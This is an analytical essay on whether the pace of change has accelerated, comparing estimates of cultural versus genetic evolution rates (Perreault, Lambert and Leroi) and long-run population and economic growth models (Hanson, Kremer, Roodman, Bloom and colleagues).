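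This is a good answer to the charge that he picked the points himself, but it does not remove a bias that all the compilers share. Every one of them lived in the present, knew recent centuries in more detail, and wrote for readers who care more about the computer than about an improvement in bacterial metabolism. They would all therefore tend to list more events from the recent past, and averaging their lists would not correct for that.

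Modis, whose lists Kurzweil used, has become one of Kurzweil's sharper critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accuses him of neglecting scientific practices such as checking the data meticulously and estimating the uncertainties. The lists need both practices. Modis derived "canonical milestones" from them and describes the milestones' dates as generally averages of clustered events, so someone has to decide how close two events must be to count as one milestone. If events 20 million years apart belong together in the Cambrian but events 20 years apart count separately in the modern era, the grouping itself spaces the milestones in proportion to their age.

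Modis also tried to test the acceleration with new data in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, which returned to his 2002 forecasts after 20 years. He says an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. His preferred S-curve put the next one at around 2033. This test at least covers events that nobody had seen when the forecasts were made. But Modis himself judged what counted as a milestone, and the importance of recent events is hard to judge.

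*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* interprets the acceleration more favourably, treating the milestones as points on a hyperbola with a singularity at a definite date. Each gap between milestones is then proportional to the time remaining until that date, rather than to the time before the present. If so, lists compiled in different centuries should all lead to the same year, but the milestones can barely test this prediction. Counting back from 2045 instead of 2005 changes the age of a million-year-old event by one part in 25,000. Only the last few milestones can fix the date, and their importance is the most open to dispute.

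### What happens when the interval gets longer

These problems don't affect a measured rate that stays the same as the interval lengthens. In one biological example, D. S. Falconer selectively bred six lines of laboratory mice for large size over 23 generations, and Gingerich calculated how fast their size increased over intervals of every length. The average rate was 0.111 haldanes over one generation, 0.110 over two and 0.111 over three, and it declined only slightly over longer intervals. Rates for single lines varied widely from one generation to the next, but the variation shrank over longer intervals because chance ups and downs cancelled out while the increase in size accumulated.

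Gingerich kept the signs when he averaged, and this affected the result. When he instead took absolute values and logarithms, as most collections of rates do, the same mice gave a slope of −0.24, even though breeding had pushed them steadily in one direction. Mice from unselected lines gave −0.84. Even a steady trend can therefore show some rate–interval effect if the method counts every chance decrease as further change.

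The number of transistors on a chip passes the check easily because the record is long and the total change is large. At one doubling every 18 months, the number doubles 30 times in 45 years. A factor-of-two error in the count for the first or last chip would change the total by one doubling in 30, and the doubling time by about three weeks. Over only three years, the same error would turn two doublings into one or three.

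Failing the check is harder to interpret, because a real acceleration can also make the measured rate fall as the interval lengthens. Suppose an economy grows 2% a year for 100 years and then 4% a year for 50. Growth is 4% a year over the last 50 years and about 2.7% a year over all 150. Someone with only these two figures couldn't tell whether growth had sped up or whether short intervals always gave higher rates. The same ambiguity affects the doubling times of AI systems, which depend on the start date.

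The remedy is to compare periods of equal length. In the example, three successive 50-year periods give 2%, 2% and 4%, which clearly shows the acceleration. O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend this and cite a study of bird extinctions that averaged rates over 100-year windows. Contrary to expectation, the highest rate in that study was not at the present.

Kurzweil's record of calculating machines does not quite meet this standard, because his first period lasted 40 years and his second lasted 16. If speed per dollar had kept doubling every three years, as it did in the first period, it would have doubled 5.3 times in the second instead of eight. Noise could explain the whole difference only if the figures for the start and end of the second period were wrong by a combined factor of about six.

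## How much faster culture changes than genes

Researchers who allow for the length of the interval over which change is measured still mostly find that culture changes faster than genes, but their estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to about 300-fold. Two of the three main estimates come from Charles Perreault, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, and the third from a group led by Ben Lambert of Imperial College London, which studied pop songs, novels, medical articles and cars.

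### Arrowheads and pots against animals

Before 2012, people had only anecdotes about how fast culture changes compared with biology, and the anecdotes conflicted. Toolmakers in northern Asia kept using tiny stone blades for more than 3,000 years, while the finches of the Galápagos change measurably from one year to the next. Perreault therefore collected 573 rates of change for artefacts from archaeological reports and compared them with 503 rates that biologists had already compiled for living and fossil animals.

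Nearly half of the artefact rates are for the dimensions of stone or metal points, and about a quarter are for the thickness of pots. Almost all of the objects are North American. Perreault used only populations that seemed to have stayed in one place, because otherwise he might have mistaken the arrival of new people for a change in the existing population's habits.

The plain averages were 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but many of the animal rates span far longer intervals, which lowers them. Perreault dealt with this by fitting a straight line to each group on logarithmic scales. With rates in darwins and the interval t in millions of years, his coefficients give

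artefacts: ln(rate) = 1.71 − 0.599 ln t
animals: ln(rate) = −1.38 − 0.793 ln t.

His model also gave each series of measurements its own level, so a study with dozens of rates couldn't dominate the result. In the table, the 100-year figures come from the two equations and the others come from the paper.

| Interval | Artefacts, darwins | Animals, darwins | Ratio | Typical change in an artefact | Typical change in an animal |
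|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 1.5 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 100 years | about 1,380 | about 375 | 3.7 | 15% | 4% |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 | 60.9 | 5.7 | 42% | 6% |

The ratio depends on the interval because the two lines have different slopes. If T is the interval in years, the artefact rate divided by the animal rate is about

1.5 × T^0.194.

Each tenfold increase in the interval therefore multiplies the ratio of cultural to biological rates of change by about 1.6. The two rates are equal over an interval of about a month.

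Culture's lead grows over time because changes in artefacts cancel out less than changes in animals do. The typical change on the logarithmic scale is about 16 times as large over 1,000 years as over one year in artefacts, but only four times as large in animals. Steady accumulation would make it 1,000 times as large, so Perreault's slopes contradict his statement that cultural change accumulates at "an increasingly faster rate". The gap between artefacts and animals would widen even if culture never sped up.

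Artefacts appear to have changed faster in recent times. A change centred on 100 years ago is typically about three times as fast as one centred on 10,000 years ago. Perreault attributes at least part of this difference to dating, since archaeologists usually have to measure change in older objects over longer intervals.

The animal data cover short intervals from living populations and very long ones from fossils, with a gap in between. To check whether the fossils were producing the result, Perreault excluded them, which left 283 animal rates. Based on the coefficients he reports, this lowers the ratio of cultural to animal rates to only about 1.1 over one year but raises it to nearly 8 over 1,000 years. Culture's long-run lead therefore doesn't depend on the fossils.

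### Adjusting for generation length

Comparing rates per year may understate culture's lead, because many of the animals measured over very short intervals live only for months, while people take about 20 years to produce the next generation. Perreault therefore recalculated the rates as change per generation, again leaving out fossils because their generation lengths are not well known. Culture changed faster at every interval. Based on his coefficients, it was about 35 times faster over one year and 42 times faster over 1,000 years.

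Much of this factor comes from converting yearly rates to rates per generation. Suppose an arrowhead design and a moth species that breeds once a year both change by 1% a year. The moth changes by 1% per generation, but the arrowhead changes by about 20% per human generation of 20 years.

The calculation also brings back the problem of unequal intervals. One year is a full generation for the moth but only a twentieth of one for people, and short intervals give high rates. We can avoid this by comparing the change over the same number of generations. According to Perreault's lines, artefacts typically change by about 7 or 8% over 20 years, and animals by 1.5% over one year. If the animals breed once a year, culture changes about five times as much as they do over one generation, and about ten times as much over 50 generations, or 1,000 human years. Culture is still clearly ahead, but these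 ratios are far smaller than 35 or 42. The standard errors and significance levels printed for the per-generation test are also inconsistent with each other, so its exact factor deserves little weight.

Both versions assume that a moth with a human lifespan would evolve about as much per generation as it does now. It might well evolve less, because slow-breeding animals tend to have smaller populations, in which fewer useful mutations appear.

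### What a blade's length leaves out

A tool's dimensions are a poor measure of how well it works. When hunters in North America replaced the spear-thrower with the bow, an archaeologist measuring their points would have recorded mainly that the points became smaller. If a smith replaces a bronze blade with an iron one of the same length, this measure shows no change.

The sample has biases in both directions. Archaeologists often can't tell a rapid change of style from the arrival of newcomers, and because Perreault kept only cases of apparent continuity, he probably lost some of the fastest changes. Objects made decades apart also end up in the same layer of soil, which blurs the differences between periods and makes change look slower. Perreault's 2018 paper *Time-averaging slows down rates of change in the archaeological record* is about this effect. In the other direction, archaeologists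 like to measure things that change regularly, because these help them date a site. Some of Perreault's data on window glass and clay pipes come from studies of how to date sites with those objects.

Some of the animal rates may include changes that aren't genetic. A lizard can grow larger in a good year without any change in its genes, and Perreault suspects that such growth inflates the animal rates over short intervals. If so, the genetic rate over one year is lower than 14,707 darwins. He also leaves open whether social norms, institutions and languages change as fast as arrowheads.

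### Songs, novels, medical articles and cars

In 2020 Ben Lambert, the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and their colleagues found that modern culture does not change faster than organisms evolve. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes the four collections they used.

| Collection | Number | Period | Examples of traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in the US Billboard Hot 100 | 17,094 | 1960–2010 | Loud guitar, smooth harmonies |
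| Petrol and diesel car models sold in the US | 2,210 | 1950–2010 | Engine power, wheelbase |
| American, Irish and English novels | 2,203 | 1840–1890 | Topics such as the English aristocracy |
| Clinical articles in the *British Medical Journal* | 170,577 | 1960–2008 | Medical subjects |

The team tracked the average value or frequency of each trait over time, as biologists do with finch beaks. They compared the results with long-running studies of Darwin's finches, two kinds of moth and a snail. They found that songs, novels, articles and cars generally changed about as fast as the animals.

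Those animals are not typical, because biologists picked them in the hope of seeing evolution happen within decades. Lambert's paper treats them as close to the upper limit of how fast organisms change, so anything that changes as fast as they do is changing quite fast.

The measured rate of change also depends on the unit. According to Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*, Lambert's team measured change in haldanes, which count standard deviations, whereas Perreault used darwins, which count proportions. Suppose car models typically differ from one another by 10% in some trait, and songs by 50%. A 10% rise in the average would then be a whole standard deviation for the cars but only a fifth of one for the songs. A music chart that includes both ballads and heavy rock can therefore change a good deal and still show a low rate of change in haldanes.

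Lambert and his colleagues explain the slow long-run change by "the action of some constraining force", which they think is a kind of selection by audiences. They propose that each trait has an optimum, a level that people currently like best, and that this optimum itself shifts slowly. In its simplest form, such a model is

next year's x = x + a(θ − x) + chance,

where x is the average of the trait among this year's works, θ is the optimum and a is the strength of the pull towards it. If a is one half, a fad that carries the average 8 points above the optimum leaves it 4 points above after a year, 2 after two years and 1 after three. Over decades, the trait moves only as far as the optimum does.

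Leroi thinks the pull comes from people liking what they already know, with a little novelty. His example is guitar rock. When the charts have had little of it for a while, it sounds fresh, and because the skill of making it never disappears, musicians can return to it until listeners have had enough. The rounded pickup trucks of the 1940s gradually became boxy, and he thinks the angles of Tesla's Cybertruck may be too sudden a change for most buyers.

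Leroi and another team had earlier applied this kind of measurement to the same pop charts. The literary scholars Underwood, Long and colleagues responded in *You say you found a revolution* by questioning whether stylistic distance between songs is what people mean by cultural change at all. The earlier study also claimed that musical change sped up sixfold during brief revolutions. Such bursts could fit with a slow average over 50 years, since much of the change in a burst may later reverse.

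The pace also depends on which feature of the charts one follows. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) found that cultural change in the charts was accelerating. Charts record what people buy and play, so they can change faster as listeners move on to new records more quickly, even if those records sound much like the old ones.

### The argument over the moths

In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the animals chosen all breed about once a year, and says the useful comparison is with a species whose generations are as long as ours. If songs change as fast as moths, he argues, then culture lets a long-lived species change as fast as a short-lived one, as his own study had found.

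Leroi replied that songs have generations too. If a song's offspring are the later songs it inspires, a year is about long enough to write, record and release them, so comparing songs with moths is fair. But he agreed that even the slowest-changing objects in his study evolve faster than human biology.

Leroi and Perreault therefore disagree little about the facts. Leroi asks whether culture and organisms change in the same way when each is measured in its own generations. Perreault asks what a slow-breeding primate gains by having culture, and that question is more relevant to whether change sped up when it began to happen through culture.

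Leroi also conceded that his team had no data on computers or mobile phones, and said computers would "almost certainly" evolve very fast compared with organisms. Transistor counts, which doubled about every two years for decades (roughly 347,000 darwins), suggest he is right. The finding of equal speed therefore applies to things like songs and novels, which people don't expect to perform better each year. Cars do improve on some measures, but buyers still want them to fit on roads and in garages.

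### How long a mammal would have needed to cover the Earth

For his second estimate, Perreault looked at how widely people had spread instead of how quickly their tools changed. In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), he asks how long a typical group of mammals would have needed to spread as widely. People occupy about 132 million square kilometres, according to Moul (2026) in *How Did Humans Take Over The Planet?* Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* adds that this is as much land as all other mammals cover together, and that grey wolves, the next most widespread mammal species, cover half as much.

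ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* reports that Perreault gathered range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and combined them into genera, families and orders. He then compared the size of each group's range with three signs of how much the group has evolved.

Perreault related the size of a mammal group's range to three traits. The first is the group's age, because adapting to new climates and foods takes time. The second is its number of species, since mammals usually enter new environments by splitting into specialists. The third is its spread of body sizes, which tends to widen as species take up different ways of life. He then used these relationships to estimate how old, how rich in species and how varied in size an ordinary mammal group would be if its range were as large as the human range.

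The answer was 88 million years and about 2,200 species, whose body sizes varied far more than people's do. *Homo sapiens* did it as one species in about 300,000 years, which is roughly 300 times faster (88 million / 300,000 ≈ 293).

This factor depends on when the human clock starts.

| Start of the human clock | Years ago | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 27 |
| Start of the Middle Pleistocene | about 774,000 | 114 |
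| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 293 |
| Start of the main expansion | 70,000 | 1,257 |

Perreault's choice matches his treatment of the other mammals, which he also times from the start of their lineages. But *Homo sapiens* began with tools and skills that its ancestors had developed. Perreault and Jonathan Paige concluded in 2024, from 3.3 million years of stone tools, that cumulative culture probably began in the Middle Pleistocene, which may be well before our species appeared. The last row also has some support, because by Moul's dates people reached Eurasia about 60,000 years ago and were hunting mammoths in the Arctic by 45,000 years ago.

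A bigger difficulty is that a group's age is how long it has existed, which may be much longer than it took to spread. A family of mammals that filled a continent in 5 million years and then stayed there for another 40 million counts as 45 million years old. The 88 million years may therefore overstate the time that genetic adaptation needs, perhaps greatly, given Gingerich's estimate that mammals could have reached their full range of body sizes in 65,000 generations.

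Age is also a weak guide to range, at least for single species. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* examined 26,345 lineages and found a real but modest effect of 0.16, which seems to mean that a species one standard deviation older than average has a range only 0.16 standard deviations larger. The link should be tighter for families and orders, because older groups have had time to accumulate more species whose ranges add up. Even so, the relationship is too loose to estimate range precisely from age. The human range is also at the extreme end of the scale, where there are few mammal groups to check an estimate against.

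### Whether culture deserves all the credit

Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, welcomed Perreault's attempt to quantify a claim that had always been vague. But he told Scientific American that cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some mixture of them might explain human success.

Perreault's figures can't show which of these abilities produced the factor of 300, because they compare one species that has all of them with thousands that have much less of each. The abilities are also hard to separate, since people learn language from others and use it as their main way of teaching.

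The evolutionary biologist Andrea Manica gives another account of the expansion in The New York Times (2025), where he doubts that there was "one magical adaptation". He suggests that as people moved into harsher environments about 70,000 years ago, groups that had been apart met and exchanged ideas, which let them move into still more places. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* builds on a similar feedback, in which larger populations can keep more culture and better technology supports larger populations. On this account, culture drives expansion only once enough people are in contact with each other.

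Genes also contributed. Moul mentions populations with inherited adaptations to high altitude, cold and protein-rich diets. The factor of 300 therefore compares the combined effect of genes and culture with the effect of genes acting mostly alone.

The way people divide up the land is better evidence for culture. World Socialist Web Site's *How humans' capacity for cultural adaptation allowed them to spread* (2026) quotes Perreault's prediction that groups sharing a language should occupy "smaller and therefore more ecologically specific ranges than biological species". His comparison of territories supported this. The Inuit and the hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari belong to one species, but neither could easily live in the other's country. Intelligence alone would not explain this, because a clever Inuit hunter would still have to learn how to find water in a desert from people who already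 know.

### Why the answers differ

| Study | What changes | Compared with | Culture's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues, 2020 | Traits of songs, novels, articles and cars | Fast-evolving animals that breed yearly | About none |
| Perreault, 2012, over one year | Dimensions of artefacts | Many kinds of animal | 1.5 times |
| Perreault, 2012, over 1,000 years | Dimensions of artefacts | Many kinds of animal | 5.7 times |
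| Perreault, 2012, per generation | Dimensions of artefacts | Living animals, by generation | 35 to 42 times |
| Perreault, 2026 | Land occupied | Groups of mammals | About 300 times |

None of these comes near the factor of 100,000 that the AI researcher Quintin Pope has estimated by other means.

The top two rows hardly conflict. Perreault found that over short periods culture changed only 1.5 times as fast as a mixed sample of animals, so that lead unsurprisingly vanished when Lambert's team chose some of the fastest-evolving animals. According to Scientific American, Lambert's paper suggests this explanation, along with differences in method.

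The gap between 5.7 and 300 is harder to explain. Longer intervals account for some of it. If Perreault's 2012 formula held over 300,000 years, far beyond the period his artefacts cover, culture would change about 17 times as fast as biology. The remaining factor of 17 would need another explanation.

One possible source is invention, which mostly doesn't show up as changes in dimensions. To settle the Arctic, people needed sewn clothing, lamps and ways of storing food, and each of these opened up land that had been closed to them. A few such inventions could greatly extend a species' range while the average tool kept changing slowly. The other likely source is the 88 million years, for the reasons given above. Nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

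### Data that could reconcile them

The simplest step would be to express the rates of change of the same objects in both units. If archaeologists published standard deviations along with their averages, anyone could calculate the rates for arrowheads in haldanes and for cars in darwins, and see how much of the disagreement between Perreault and Lambert comes from the choice of unit.

Biologists could help resolve the argument over generations by measuring slow-breeding animals. Elephants, apes and giant tortoises breed at ages closer to ours than moths do, and museums hold specimens of many such animals going back a century or more. If these animals' rate of evolution falls in proportion to their generation length, Perreault's conversion is sound.

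Measuring performance would be more informative than measuring dimensions. Experimenters can copy old tools and test how deeply a point penetrates, how much heat a garment holds or how much grain a stone grinds in an hour. They can take similar measurements of animals, such as bite force or the insulation of their fur.

The most useful figure for the range estimate would be how long mammal groups took to spread, which palaeontologists can sometimes work out from dated fossils. Horses, camels and elephants all left fossils on several continents. If such groups typically filled their ranges within a few million years of first appearing, the factor of 300 would shrink to perhaps a few tens.

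To test Mesoudi's alternatives, researchers need animals that have some of the human abilities without the others. African wild dogs hunt and raise pups together but seem to pass on few traditions, while chimpanzees pass on techniques for using tools. If cooperative mammals covered much more land than expected from their age and number of species, cooperation would explain part of what Perreault attributes to culture.

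## Whether growth over millennia was smooth, stepwise or slowing

Perreault's comparison of culture with genes doesn't show whether human change as a whole has been speeding up. Economists study this using two long series, world population and gross world product (the value of everything people produce in a year). Both grew far faster in the 20th century than in the Stone Age. Growth rates may have stayed steady for long periods and jumped between them, or risen all along. Some researchers argue that progress is getting harder and may now be slowing.

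### Foraging, farming and industry as separate exponentials

The economist Robin Hanson quantified the stepwise view of growth in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product since two million BC, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long.

His simplest model adds exponentials together. If most of an economy doubles every 900 years and a tiny new part doubles every 15, the total follows the old part for a long time and then switches to the new one. This model needed an extra term with no obvious meaning, because the change from farming to industry was too gradual. Hanson therefore preferred to combine an old mode x and a new mode y as

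(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. The larger a is, the sharper the switch. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers competed with foragers for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
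| Size of the largest animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Extra term | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson includes brain size, which doesn't measure economic output, only as a rough guide to what came before. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry also looks odd, since the world economy was then doubling about every 15 years. In his preferred model, industry was still taking over from farming and would contribute more than farming only from 2020. The formula implies growth of about 5.5% a year by then. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year, so the expected speed-up has not come.

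Hanson extrapolated by assuming that the next growth mode would outpace industry by as much as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors. In the preferred model those factors were about 150, 250 and 140, and dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by them gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The simple-sum model gives a wider range, from 18 days to four years, because it counts the unexplained 58-year term as a mode. To estimate when the next mode would begin, he assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Some versions of this calculation put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, when no such transition occurred, and others put it between 2067 and 2120.

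By 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson was using the observed doubling time of 15 years for industry, which made its growth 60 times as fast as farming's. Econlib (2008) quotes his conclusion that another 60- to 250-fold jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, but 15 years divided by those factors is 3 to 13 weeks. Both ranges extrapolate from two jumps, or three if the growth of brains is counted. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode.

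The model did do well on one test. When Hanson fitted the simple sum only to data up to 1900, it predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted 22-fold. But industry was already well established by 1900, so this tests whether the model can project growth in a mode that has already begun, and is little evidence of whether it can predict a new one.

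### Growth that rises with size

The rival reading needs only one equation. If Y is population or output, then

dY/dt = aY^(1+b).

When b is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth at rate a. When b is positive, the growth rate is aYᵇ, which rises as Y rises. The time that Y takes to double is

T = Y^(−b) × (1 − 2^(−b)) / (ab).

Each time Y doubles, Y^(−b) is multiplied by 2^(−b), so each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes time T, these shrinking doubling times add up to T / (1 − 2^(−b)), at which point Y reaches infinity.

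| b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to infinity, in first doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | never |
| 0.55 | 68% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 1.22 | 43% | 1.75 |

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a milk bottle because the flies compete for food, but that a larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate and work together against nature. In their best fit, b was very close to 1, the average error was about 7%, and population reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They gave the date as Friday 13 November, mostly as a joke.

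Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming* that population was still slightly above the curve in 1994. After that it quickly fell behind. The formula gives 27 billion people for 2020, when there were actually about 7.8 billion.

The best-known estimate for the economy comes from *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague, for example, can delay everything that follows, and fitted it to world product since 10,000 BC. He found b = 0.55 (standard error 0.05). *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a version for general readers, puts the median date of the explosion at 2047, give or take 16 years. He had hoped that the random shocks would make the explosion merely possible, but the model put the chance of avoiding it at only 1 in 10⁶⁹. He regards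 the prediction as impossible and takes it as a sign that the long-run path of the economy is unstable.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar b, between 0.5 and 0.75, but the date at which growth would become infinite depends on which centuries one extrapolates from. Growth between AD 0 and 500 gives a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 gives about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 gives the late 20th century, whereas truly hyperbolic growth would give the same date for every period.

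### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives the usual explanation for why growth should rise with size. A plough feeds only the family that uses it, but everyone can use the idea of a plough at once. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them. Technology A therefore improves at a rate proportional to the population p:

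growth rate of A = gp,

where g is the inventiveness of an average person.

Kremer then assumes, following Malthus, that before modern times people had more children whenever they had more food, so that income per person always fell back to subsistence. Better technology therefore led to more people. If the share of land in production is 1 − α, the population that can live at subsistence grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With a land share of one third, a 1% improvement feeds about 3% more people. Combining the two steps gives

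growth rate of p = gp / (1 − α),

which is the hyperbolic equation with b = 1.

The same loop can run through the whole economy. In one of Roodman's examples, an economy starts with one unit each of workers, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, all four inputs double. The extra workers, capital and skills together double output, and the better technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, and in the next generation it raises each input from 2 to 6. Output rises to 6 × 6, or 36, which is a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

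Kremer tested his version on population estimates going back a million years. Growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each extra billion people. Many of his early estimates are thousands of years apart and the recent ones only a decade, so the rate–interval effect could produce such a pattern. But the relationship also appeared when he used windows of nearly equal length. From his table, growth averaged less than 0.1% a year in every 200-year window between 200 BC and AD 1000, 0.22% between 1400 and 1600, 0.25% between 1600 and 1800, and 0.94% between 1800 and 1990. So at least over the last two thousand years, differences in interval length don't explain the acceleration in these estimates.

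His other test used regions that lost contact when the seas rose at the end of the ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

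Kremer ranks the four regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, then Australia, and finally Tasmania. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. If size made no difference, the chance of the two rankings matching would be 1 in 24.

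That is suggestive, but a sample of four is too small to separate the effect of population from that of other things that come with a large area, such as Eurasia's greater variety of domesticable plants and animals. The test is clearer evidence against the idea that technology advances at the same pace everywhere, regardless of population.

### What happened when birth rates fell

The loop depends on each improvement in technology producing more people, which stopped happening in the 20th century. As people became richer they had fewer children, and the world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. By contrast, Kremer's fitted line would give growth of over 4% a year for a population of 8 billion.

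Kremer had expected population growth to level off eventually, and he stresses that it fell because incomes rose, while wars and epidemics caused the earlier dips. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1998) includes this change in a single model covering the period from the Malthusian world to the fall in birth rates. In Galor's later account, advancing technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

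Economies can still grow when higher output no longer leads to more people, but there is less reason for growth to accelerate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, points out that growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. He thinks that the feedback between people and ideas, followed by the fall in birth rates, can explain both patterns.

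But steady growth is itself puzzling. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while American population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Roodman observes that standard growth models produce a constant rate only if an economist assumes that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate by itself. He therefore can't rule out that the last two centuries of steady growth are a pause in a longer acceleration.

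### How much the ancient figures can bear

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, so historians estimate it from a few later censuses in places such as Rome and China, from archaeology, and from guesses about how many people a given way of life could feed. Most of these studies use figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who, in a remark Roodman quotes, implied that they had occasionally made up numbers.

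Figures for ancient world product are even less like measurements. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income. The early part of the economic series is therefore the population series in different units, so fitting a curve to both does not provide two independent tests. Kremer also worried that historians might have used a theory of growth to fill gaps in the data. He thought that if McEvedy and Jones had such a theory, it was one of sudden spurts followed by levelling off, which would count against his smooth curve.

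Whether growth among foragers looks steady or accelerating depends largely on which population estimates are used. Kremer used estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. In these, the population doubles about every 230,000 years before 300,000 BC, every 160,000 years after that date, and every 22,000 years between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. By these estimates, growth was accelerating before anyone farmed. Hanson replaced Deevey's figures with two newer ones, 10,000 people at two million BC and half a million at about 750,000 BC. These give a doubling time of about 220,000 years before 750,000 BC and 250,000 years from then until 10,000 BC, which looks like one steady exponential. But three data points are weak evidence for a single growth mode lasting two million years. In his post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

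Hanson also compared the two readings directly. His models missed the data by less than 2% on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison gives his models an advantage, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one commenter complains that researchers in this field, including Hanson, rarely say how they measure the quality of a fit.

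Roodman's test is better because he checks his smooth model against data he didn't use to fit it. He fitted it to everything before a given date, ran it forward thousands of times, and checked where the next actual figure ranked among the results. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the chance of that for any three given dates would be one in a thousand. The 19th century therefore seems to have been a real break, as Hanson's reading requires. The four figures since 1990 were all unusually low. Recent growth also falls short of the simple equation. With b at 0.55 and an explosion in 2047, the last doubling before 2019 should have taken about 13 years, but it took 19.

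A single break in the 19th century doesn't show that growth was stepwise throughout history. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refits world population from 10,000 BC to 2023 and finds that growth began as an exponential that doubled about every 2,100 years, gradually became faster than exponential, and turned hyperbolic around 1700. Any steps may also have been gradual. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson says only that each transition took less time than one doubling in the mode before it, which for the industrial revolution allows up to about a thousand years.

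### Research that takes more people

The case for a slowdown rests on how much effort each improvement takes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

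Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research on better maize and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, while yields grew no faster than before. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, had fallen by a factor of 41, or by half about every 13 years.

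These figures show that people kept up the pace of improvement in chips and crops by spending more on research. They also depend on measuring improvement in percentages. Going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts as much as going from 20 billion to 40 billion, although the second step adds ten million times as many. Percentages are the natural choice for explaining economic growth, but someone who counted added transistors would find that researchers had become vastly more productive.

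The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, argues that research productivity has been falling for as long as anyone can tell, even when growth was fastest. For example, doctors in the 1860s could save many lives by washing their hands, but doctors now have to sequence genomes to make further progress. If so, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas can't by itself explain why growth would slow now and not earlier.

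The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation, which Kremer discusses, that shows when they would slow it:

growth rate of A = gp / A^(1−φ).

If φ is below 1, every advance makes the next percentage gain harder. Technology can then grow steadily only if the number of researchers keeps growing, and its long-run growth rate is n / (1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Roodman notes that one of Bloom and colleagues' estimates corresponds to a φ of −2.1. With that value, technology grows about 1% a year in the long run if the number of researchers grows 3% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly.

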